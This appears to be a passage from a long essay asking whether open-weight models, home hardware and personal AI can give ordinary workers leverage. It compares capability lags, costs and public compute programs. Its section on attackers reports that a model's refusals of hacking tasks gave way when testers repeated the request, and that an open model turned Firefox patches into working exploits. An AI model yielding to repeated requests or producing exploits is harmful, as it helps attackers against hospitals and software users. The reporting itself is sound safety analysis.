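Jobs that exist only because rules require them may still be worth having for a while, even if one objects to asking people to do work that nobody needs. Drago and Laine want time for ordinary people to acquire a stake in AI, and 26 years would be far more than they expect to get. But workers usually need leverage to win such rules. The dockworkers won theirs after a three-day strike in October 2024 that stopped container traffic from Maine to Texas. When the contract expires in 2030, they will have to bargain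 for its limits on automation again. If terminals elsewhere are running without people by then, a strike will threaten employers much less.

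## Broad access to frontier and open-weight models

The dockworkers won limits on automation because they could stop container traffic. Most people can't stop anything so valuable. Supporters of wide access want to give them another source of leverage by letting them use the same AI as the companies that might replace them.

Suppose an accounting firm lays off a bookkeeper because an AI system can now keep its clients' books. If the bookkeeper can use that system too, she can start her own business and undercut the firm. Her former colleagues can threaten to do the same, which helps them when they ask for a raise. If several companies offer similar systems, competition keeps the price down, and no single supplier can put her out of business by closing her account.

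Access depends heavily on price. Drago and Laine worry about an AI system that can do a skilled job and costs about $20,000 a year. A company would save money by replacing an employee with it, but few individuals could afford it. Drago and Laine favor open-weight models partly because free alternatives limit what AI companies can charge.

Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. One set of tasks cost $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Another set cost $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

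### Using a model, running it and knowing how it was made

Most people use AI through the website of the company that runs it, or through its API, which lets one program use another. They need no special hardware and can use the best models on the market. But the company can raise the price, change the model or cut them off. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice.

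The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off people who have downloaded it and doesn't see their data. The best of these models are too large for a home computer, so most users rent machines or pay a hosting company. Several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer turned away by one can go to another. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

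People who can run a model still need its training code and a detailed account of its training data to build the next version. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 survey of open models by Mozilla. None of the 16 notable releases Mozilla counted came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Users can keep running these models, but they depend on the publishers for better ones.

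### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because index scores are uncertain, an open model counted as having caught up even if it scored slightly lower. If it had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

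Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked for the first public closed model that scored at least as high as each open-weight model. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

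The lag depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4, and it has fallen a day further behind every day since. The lag will shrink again when somebody publishes a better open model. Epoch AI's daily average accounts for this rise and fall, while a figure from release day captures the lag at its smallest.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new type. It took 8.5 months for models trained to reason at length before answering and 4.8 months for models that work well as agents. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that the average lag was three months up to October 2025 and has since grown slightly. These findings can both be right, because the leading companies now release models much more often. Open models match a given breakthrough sooner, but by then the leading companies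 have released more advanced models.

Open models lag further behind in hacking. AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months.

These figures probably understate the real gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

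A laboratory may also have a stronger model that it hasn't released, as both Epoch AI and Raschka acknowledge. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished Mythos, its most capable model at the time, 114 days before releasing Fable. If Fable 5.1 had also waited 114 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 207 days behind what Anthropic's own staff could use, instead of 93. Developers of open models also need time between training and release, so the true figure would be lower.

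Measured lags could become even more misleading if the leading companies stopped releasing their best models. Open models would catch up with the last public ones, so the gap would appear to close even though the companies were using much better models internally.

### Why open models keep up, and why they might stop

A company behind the leader can see which of the leader's ideas worked. It can read published research, reverse-engineer products and hire people who know how they were built. It can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that distillation gets too much attention. Leading American laboratories pay very large sums for practice environments in which models learn to do tasks. Followers, often in China, later buy the same environments at a steep discount.

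Rivalry between publishers also helps. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, DeepSeek or Z.ai could win over its users.

Followers have so far managed with much less computation than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. Epoch estimates, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 11 times as many and xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as many. The leaders' extra computation may matter more if followers have fewer shortcuts to copy. Lambert expects open models to struggle as competition moves from programming to fields such as law, accounting and health care, where much less of the useful data is public.

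The few companies that publish strong models could also stop. Meta published its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's newer Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Publishing helps a company that is behind attract users and push down the leaders' prices, but once the company catches up, it has more to lose by giving its best model away.

Governments may not leave the choice to companies. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports these terms:

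- The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs.
- Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.
- Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing.
- Exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules are ready.

The draft would also prohibit some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

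The exemption protects models that people have already downloaded, but a new model containing restricted technology would apparently still need a license, even if a simplified one. Beijing would therefore have more control over access that a supplier can't revoke, such as downloadable weights, than over access that it can.

China has not cut off anyone's access to its models so far. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In August, Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off access.

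If new releases stopped, existing copies would work as well as before but would quickly become less competitive. A business using a model three months behind the frontier would be a year behind after nine months. Other publishers, such as Amazon, could replace some of the missing releases.

### Attackers get access too

Attackers can download an open-weight model as easily as legitimate users can. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can do these things once copies are on strangers' computers. Publishers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro at first refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

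Browser developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos, who argues against publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

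Drago and Laine would address this danger through the "Avert" part of their program, which strengthens defenses instead of restricting access. They expect no single defense to be perfect, so they want several layers. If someone got past DNA screening and made a dangerous virus, for example, better ventilation could still limit the damage. They distrust temporary restrictions, because governments have often kept the powers they took in a crisis. They also think an AI system would have a harder time seizing power if everyone else had capable AI, at least if that system couldn't improve itself extremely fast.

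The plan works only if defenses are in place first. Open-weight models lag frontier models by 4 to 7 months, so a hospital has about that long to prepare before attackers can use today's best AI hacking abilities without safeguards. A software company might fix its code in that time, but refitting the ventilation in a country's schools and offices would take years.

A developer can help by releasing a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published successively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months while it watched for misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before models like it became widely available.

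Anthropic went further in late November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with their capabilities (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to work such as security and safeguards (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

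The case for restriction is that developers can greatly reduce the danger if they keep control of their models. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well the developer has tested them. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". No government can reverse the release of an open-weight model, so such a rule would have to block the release beforehand.

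One company's pause can't keep a capability from attackers for long if open models catch up within months. A lasting restriction would have to cover the publishers of open models, and most of the best open models are Chinese. Such a restriction would also leave the most powerful AI with a small group. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). After that, its researchers could use a model that isn't available to the public.

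Short delays that give defenders a head start fit Drago and Laine's strategy reasonably well, because everyone still gets access eventually. The choice is harder when society has no good defense against what a model can do. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, keeping it from the public would probably be worth the loss of leverage.

### Public programs

Governments can widen access without publishing dangerous models, by paying for people to use computers or AI services. Several programs were running in 2025:

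- The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which lends researchers computing power, data and models, had reached more than 400 research teams by August 2025.
- India's government made more than 38,000 AI chips available to start-ups and researchers at about 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar.
- Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in July 2025.
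- Estonia began a program in September 2025 to give 20,000 high school students AI tools and teach them how to use them.
- Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center published Apertus in September 2025, including its weights, training code and an account of its data.

Apertus offers the kind of openness that Mozilla found missing from the leading open models, but it was well behind the frontier at release. The other totals measure how many people or chips a program has, not whether anyone's bargaining position improved.

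These programs are also small compared with the leading laboratories. Each of Isambard-AI's chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 would occupy the whole machine for about a month, GPT-5 for a year and Grok 4 for seven years. Public computing on this scale could support many small projects or one respectable open model, but it couldn't keep up with the frontier.

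### Equal access doesn't make people essential

Suppose a town has 50 tax advisers who each prepare 4 returns a day, or 200 in total, and a new AI system lets each of them prepare 20. If lower prices raise demand to 300 returns a day, 15 advisers can meet it, and the other 35 are no longer needed. If residents can get equally good returns from the system on their own, none of the 50 are needed.

Access has made every adviser more productive and the town better off. But withholding their help gives advisers leverage only if clients can't get it elsewhere, and wide access lets clients get the AI without them. To keep some leverage, an adviser needs something else that clients need, such as years of knowledge about a complicated family business.

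People with access to the same model can also have unequal resources for running it. If an AI agent costs $1 an hour to run, the bookkeeper who started her own business might be able to afford ten, while her old employer runs ten thousand. She may still do well by serving clients who trust her, but her old employer doesn't need to rehire her.

Wide access gives people leverage over AI companies. If customers can easily switch to an open model, a company that raises prices or mistreats them will lose revenue. But customers have this leverage only while they have money to spend, and most people get their money from work.

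## The gap between models on personal hardware and the frontier

People who run AI on their own hardware have to settle for fairly small models, because the best open-weight models don't fit on a home computer.

### What fits in memory

A model runs quickly only if its parameters fit in fast memory, which on a gaming computer means the memory on the graphics card. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 64 GB, twice the 32 GB on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card.

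Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its parameters. A 4-bit parameter can have only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit one, but it takes up a quarter of the space. At 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB and fits on the card.

Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits makes it somewhat less accurate. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on graduate-level questions. It scored 54.5 percent at 16 bits, 52 percent at 8 bits and 49 percent at 4 bits. They recommend running a larger model at 4 bits rather than a smaller one at 16, but in their example the two score almost the same. Qwen3-14B at 4 bits takes up 7 GB, while the 4-billion-parameter version at 16 bits takes up 8 GB and scored 48.5 percent.

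The card also needs room for a cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache when the text is 8,000 tokens long, plus 2 GB for other software. On those assumptions, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. But some models write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer, which can raise the cache to 15 GB. That leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters, unless the user compresses the cache.

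Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights need about 1.4 TB of memory, or 44 graphics cards with 32 GB each.

### How fast a home computer can write

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read every parameter it uses from memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The maximum speed is therefore

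tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where the bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read each second.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion parameters but uses about 12.9 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it fills 23.5 GB of memory, but the processor reads only about 6.5 GB for each token.

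| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum speed, 32 billion parameters, all in use | Maximum speed, Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Apple Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 34 tokens/s | 85 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 112 tokens/s | 278 tokens/s |
| Nvidia B200 (data center) | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 500 tokens/s | 1,240 tokens/s |

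Real speeds are lower, partly because the processor also has to read the cache, but bandwidth explains most of the difference between devices. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same small model on the phone and the Mac, the phone took 36.8 seconds per question and the Mac took 3.5. The phone was about 10.5 times slower, and its bandwidth is about 9 times lower.

### Why data centers are cheaper

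When one person runs a model on a graphics card, the card may read 16 GB to produce a single token, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. A data center can read the same 16 GB once and produce the next token for dozens of customers.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the energy an 8-billion-parameter model used per question on a B200 chip. It used 6,449 joules when answering one question at a time and 548 when answering 64 at a time. The chip drew about 3.5 times as much power with 64 at a time, but these figures imply that it answered about 41 times as many questions per second.

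Someone who runs several agents at home can also process their requests together. But each agent needs its own cache, and an RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model has room for only one 7 GB cache.

It is hard to save money by running a model at home. In August 2025, an online service charged 45 cents per million output tokens for the model Qwen3-32B. An RTX 5090 generating 112 tokens a second, day and night, would produce 9.7 million tokens a day, worth about $4.35. A $5,000 card would take more than three years to pay for itself, before electricity. Using the card to read long documents would add some value, but few people would keep it busy all day. Privacy and independence are better reasons to own one.

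### What the hardware costs now

Home computers were catching up until recently. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the memory available to AI models on consumer hardware grew from 10–20 GB in 2020 to 128–512 GB by 2025, mostly because companies such as Apple let the processor and graphics unit share memory. They warned that rising memory prices could slow this progress, and prices have since risen steeply.

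The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and cost less than $2,500 in August 2025. It now costs at least $5,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). The 44 cards for Kimi K3 would therefore cost at least $220,000, not including the computers to put them in. Cheaper cards have become more expensive too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compares the lowest prices in ten countries and reports a 35 percent increase in three months.

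AI data centers are a large part of the reason memory has become so expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate that revenue from DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 percent. That implies the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) expects memory and storage chips to account for 68 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47 percent in 2026. So people who want to be independent of AI companies have to bid against them for memory.

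DRAM prices don't seem likely to fall soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that they will keep rising in 2027, though more slowly in each half. The forecast increases compound to between 8 and 31 percent over the four quarters.

### How far behind home models are

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It drew one trend line through the scores of these models and another through the scores of the best models of any kind, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests, and a little over 7 months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was 12.4 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

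Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The LMArena result is consistent with this, since developers can't know what voters will ask, though voters may also reward a pleasant style.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models, each using at most 20 billion parameters at a time, on about a million chat messages and reasoning questions. For 88.7 percent of these requests, at least one of the models could answer successfully. The best single model could handle 23.2 percent of requests in 2023 and 71.3 percent in 2025.

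The 88.7 percent figure is too optimistic for someone with a gaming card, for three reasons:

- It assumes that the user always knows which model will give the best answer.
- The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, needs about 60 GB even at 4 bits. Qwen3-14B, which fits easily on a gaming card, handled about 60 percent.
- In the chat test, a local model succeeded if a judge considered its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B. That is a large open-weight model, but it wasn't the frontier even then.

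### Why the tests disagree

Small models often match large ones on chat messages because the messages are easy enough for both, but they fall behind on harder questions. At least one local model could handle 98.9 percent of chat messages about architecture and engineering, but only 40.8 percent of the reasoning questions in the same field.

Agent tasks can widen the gap much further, because they take many steps and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Suppose a home model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a frontier model 99 percent. The difference is hard to notice on a single question, but on a 50-step task in which neither model recovers from mistakes, the home model succeeds about 8 percent of the time and the frontier model about 61 percent.

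The measured gap also depends on how tests are weighted, even for open-weight models of any size, which trail the frontier by four months on average. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on an index that gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. It was more than 5 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each test's difficulty. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot had published results, but none of the 35 was a serious test of advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, which is a serious test of it, Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old model.

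A model's lag can mean either the time since the frontier was at the model's present level or the time until the model's developers reach the present frontier. By the first measure, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 5 months behind. By the second, he expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its release. The second figure is more relevant to someone who needs today's best abilities, but it is a forecast.

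### Is the real gap measured in years?

By mid-2026 some people thought that models running on home computers were years behind the frontier. The best evidence for this view comes from agent tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested several open-weight models on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve using tools such as a web browser. Qwen3-30B, which would fit on a gaming graphics card, completed 8.6 percent of the tasks, although it was running on eight data-center chips. When researchers introduced GAIA in 2023, GPT-4 with plugins completed 15 percent.

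Even the much larger Qwen3-235B completed only 5.5 percent, which suggests that the Qwen models worked badly with the agent software in this test. That may explain why a model from 2025 scored below one from 2023. Small models trained to work as agents might do much better.

Adding known delays also gives a gap of close to two years. The longest lag in Epoch AI's estimate was 12.4 months, and GPT-4's wait for release was 218 days. Together, these put a model on a gaming card about 20 months behind what a leading company's own staff might be using. Both are the highest figures available, so a typical gap is probably shorter.

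Models on personal hardware could therefore plausibly be years behind the frontier on long agent tasks, especially if the frontier includes unreleased models. They are clearly not years behind on everyday questions, many of which a small model already answers about as well as a large one.

Even a gap of months can matter a lot when progress is fast. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, a model a year behind can complete tasks only an eighth as long. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The best score on that test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, so seven months at that pace corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

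### One agent and ten thousand

A frontier company can also run far more copies of its model than a person can run at home. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

That is 880,000 agent-hours. A personal computer running one equally capable agent day and night would need about 100 years to match it, and one running ten agents would still need about ten years.

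These figures compare amounts of work, so they don't show how long one agent would need to find the proof. Many of the 10,000 agents may have pursued dead ends or repeated each other's work, while a single agent could learn from each failure before trying again. But a weaker agent might never find the proof.

The difference in quantity will remain even if small models eventually match today's frontier models. scaling01 similarly argues that the number and speed of a country's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run.

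Renting computers lets people run more agents than they could at home. At $1 an hour per agent, 880,000 agent-hours would cost $880,000, which a medium-sized business could afford but most individuals couldn't. Renting may also get harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, people with a computer at home would still have some AI, but someone with a single graphics card would have very little compared with the companies that could outbid everyone else.

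### When a lag matters

A lag matters little when a task has a fixed standard. A baker who wants to translate a menu needs a correct translation, and once a home model can produce one, a better model at a rival bakery doesn't make that translation less useful. The same is true of transcribing an interview or finding the notice period in a lease. Small models have become good enough for many such tasks in the last three years, and they will remain so even if the frontier moves further ahead.

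A lag matters much more when people compete directly with those who have stronger models. A tenant in a legal dispute needs better arguments than the landlord's, and a small investor needs to notice a bargain before a hedge fund does. A better home model doesn't help if the other side's model improves as much.

Votes on LMArena give a rough idea of how a small disadvantage can add up. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a rating of 1,461, and the best model in Epoch AI's data that could run on a gaming graphics card had 1,382. A 79-point lead means that voters would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61 percent of the time. If a dispute consisted of 25 such comparisons and went to whoever won most of them, the side with GPT-5 would win about 87 percent of the time. Real disputes don't work quite like this, but many do involve a long series of moves.

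Some fixed standards also become competitive. A clear, well-written cover letter used to make a job applicant stand out. When every applicant has a model that can write one, employers compare the letters on something else or stop reading them.

Home models are most useful for tasks that need only a fixed level of capability, but these tasks give people little leverage. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) argues that companies will find it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, because models with the same abilities soon run on consumer hardware. The same applies to people, such as tax advisers whose clients can run the same model.

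Many people will probably run a small model at home and pay for a stronger one when they need it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day in which users made 80 million requests. Small local models could answer about 81 percent of them correctly. A program that chose the right model 80 percent of the time cut costs by 59 percent compared with sending every request to a large model in a data center. Users would rely on AI companies much less often but would still need them for the hardest requests, which may include those where the user is competing with someone who has a stronger model.

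## Personal AI trained on and loyal to one user

A tax adviser gains no advantage from a model that all her clients can also use. Personal AI is meant to give people an advantage by training each person's model on knowledge that few others have.

A wine importer may spend twenty years learning which growers will sell her their best barrels, which restaurants pay late, and what each buyer likes. If an AI system learned all this from her, she might serve 300 restaurants instead of 30. A rival without the same knowledge couldn't easily match her, even with a more powerful model.

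In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine give two reasons to expect such knowledge to stay valuable. The first is the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central control works badly because much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and unwritten. The second is that once AI can analyze any information cheaply, the hard part will be getting the information, physically and legally, and the people who hold it could refuse to provide it.

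In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, AI researcher Raffel (2025) writes that a personal model would ideally raise its owner's value because others could use it only by working with the owner. He doubts that ordinary models on people's own computers would protect their jobs, since an employer could still give the work to a cheaper AI system. He also says that developers would need ways to stop people from stealing personal models.

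### Building a personal model

The importer would start by collecting her emails, invoices, tasting notes and calendar. The simplest way to use them is retrieval, in which software searches the records for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. If she corrects a record, the next answer can reflect the correction. But retrieval can miss relevant records that nobody thinks to search for. A search for a new restaurant's name won't find her notes on a similar place that went bankrupt.

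She could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her records. Changing every parameter would be expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and adds two small matrices beside each large one. *Personalized Pieces* (2024) gives the output of a layer as

z = Wv + BAv

- v is the list of n numbers that enters the layer, and z is the list of d numbers that comes out.
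- W is the original matrix, with d × n parameters, which training doesn't change.
- A has r × n parameters and B has d × r. Training adjusts only these two.
- r, the rank, is a small number such as 16.

If d and n are both 4,096, W has about 16.8 million parameters, while A and B together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. For a model with 224 such matrices, the complete set of additions, called an adapter, would have about 29 million parameters and take up 59 MB at two bytes per parameter. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* proposed in 2024 that each user own such an adapter and plug it into a shared model.

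A 59-megabyte adapter fits easily on a phone, but a supplier with a million customers would have to store 59 terabytes. *PLUME* (2026) describes separate adapters as too expensive for large numbers of users and says they often overfit, learning chance details of one person's data instead of lasting patterns. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) avoids training each adapter by using another network to generate it from the user's profile in one pass.

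In the next stage, preference feedback, the importer picks the better of two draft letters or corrects one, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind she prefers. In the 2026 essay *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern wants models to ask their owners for such feedback and update their weights after every correction. Otherwise the weights stay the same, and an hour spent correcting a model is mostly wasted.

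Finally, the model needs somewhere to run. The importer's own computer gives her the most control but can hold only a fairly small model. The alternative is confidential computing, which uses a protected area of a data-center processor, called an enclave, that is designed to keep even the data center's operator from reading what is inside. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe how this works:

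- The user's device and the enclave agree on a temporary secret key.
- The enclave proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip running in confidential mode. This step is called attestation.
- The device encrypts each message, and only the enclave can decrypt it.

The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and any system that monitors for abuse, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference covers using the same protection to keep the supplier's model secret, as well as the customer's data.

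| Step | What the user controls | What suppliers still control |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting records | What to include or delete | Whether online services let users export their data |
| Retrieval | Which records the model can search | The model that reads them |
| Adapter | A file to keep or destroy, if the supplier hands it over | The base model that the adapter needs |
| Preference feedback | Which answers count as better | Habits and refusals from the original training |
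| Own device | Access, privacy and when to update | Whether a better base model ever appears |
| Enclave | Who can read the data | The hardware, the price and whether the service continues |

An adapter generally works only with the base model it was trained for. If the importer rents that model and the supplier retires it, she has to train a new adapter, so her original records are worth keeping even after training.

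### Alignment to the user

Suppose a restaurant asks the importer for another month to pay. An assistant that follows instructions can write a polite refusal if she asks for one. A model aligned to her would apply her rule of giving extra time only to customers who ask before the bill is due, even if she has never stated it.

Drago and Laine call this "alignment to the user". They say most alignment work aims at a general idea of human values, or in practice at a company's statement or a political compromise. They think this work assumes that a model can adapt to each user just by following instructions. They expect that an agent acting for someone across most of the economy will need a much more detailed understanding of that person's judgment and taste.

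Gwern distrusts ordinary chatbots because their suppliers profit from advertising and subscriptions, and would profit more from replacing users. Gwern would instead have a model imitate one person's values and ask that person when it is unsure. This approach avoids having to decide what is good for everyone, and Gwern thinks it could make agents more than 99 percent autonomous.

The remaining 1 percent limits how much one person can direct. Suppose each agent makes 60 decisions an hour and asks the importer about one in a hundred, and she needs a minute to answer each question. A hundred agents would take up all her time. If they learned to ask about only one decision in ten thousand, she could direct 10,000 of them. A personal model that imitates its owner better therefore lets her do more work, but it also makes that work depend less on her.

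### Duties to other people

A person's records are also records of other people. Ten years of messages include what friends wrote in confidence, and the friends haven't agreed to let an AI system learn from them. Commercial assistants can now connect to such archives. The strongest public objection to one of these products was made on behalf of the people at the other end of the conversations, according to Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*

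Loyalty can also conflict with honesty. The importer might want her agent to tell a restaurant that another buyer has offered more, when there is no other buyer. Lawyers face similar conflicts, and their profession expects them to argue for a client and keep the client's secrets without lying to the court. A developer could give a personal AI similar limits, but an owner who controls an open-weight model could train them away. Raffel worries about this too, but would rather make misuse expensive than keep all models closed. A supplier could enforce limits in an enclave by monitoring for abuse, though this would weaken the privacy the enclave was meant to provide.

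A model that faithfully imitates its owner may not be good for them. Gwern describes a great-aunt who stopped taking phone calls because she no longer trusted herself to recognize scams. A model that copied her judgment exactly would fall for the same scams. Gwern wants a model that does what its owner would do, only better, but such a model has to identify which of the owner's habits are mistakes.

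### Products and evidence in 2026

Drago and Laine's company, Workshop Labs, came closest to their idea. Its product, Garden, was meant to learn a user's voice, style and areas of knowledge from emails, documents and calendar events. Workshop Labs advertised it as "AI that makes you irreplaceable". Raffel isn't sure whether the team has kept working on personal models since joining Thinking Machines.

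Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July. It isn't the strongest available, but customers can adapt it to their needs. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the release as a bet that businesses want a model they can customize. A business that adapts a model to its staff's expertise can keep that expertise when the staff leave, so it may want the opposite of what Workshop Labs promised.

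Other companies sell assistants that know a lot about their users:

- Town, which launched in June with $55 million in funding, connects to a user's email and calendar. Platformer reports that it builds a profile of the user's communication style, work patterns and closest coworkers.
- Littlebird reads the user's screen and follows meetings so that it can answer questions about current projects, according to Bowden (2026), in *AI Assistant Littlebird Launches With $11M in Seed Funding*.
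- Delphi lets experts build chatbots from their own material, as Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025) describes.

Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish personalized agents, which adapt to a user, from personal agents, which are meant to replicate one. Town and Littlebird are mainly personalized agents, while Delphi's chatbots are closer to personal agents.

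To test how well replication works, Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of them, using retrieval from ten years of messages. Friends and colleagues of that author acted as judges, chatting with two hidden players about a set topic. When the players were the author and the system, the judges picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the players were the system and a friend also imitating the author, the judges took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, both results could easily be due to chance.

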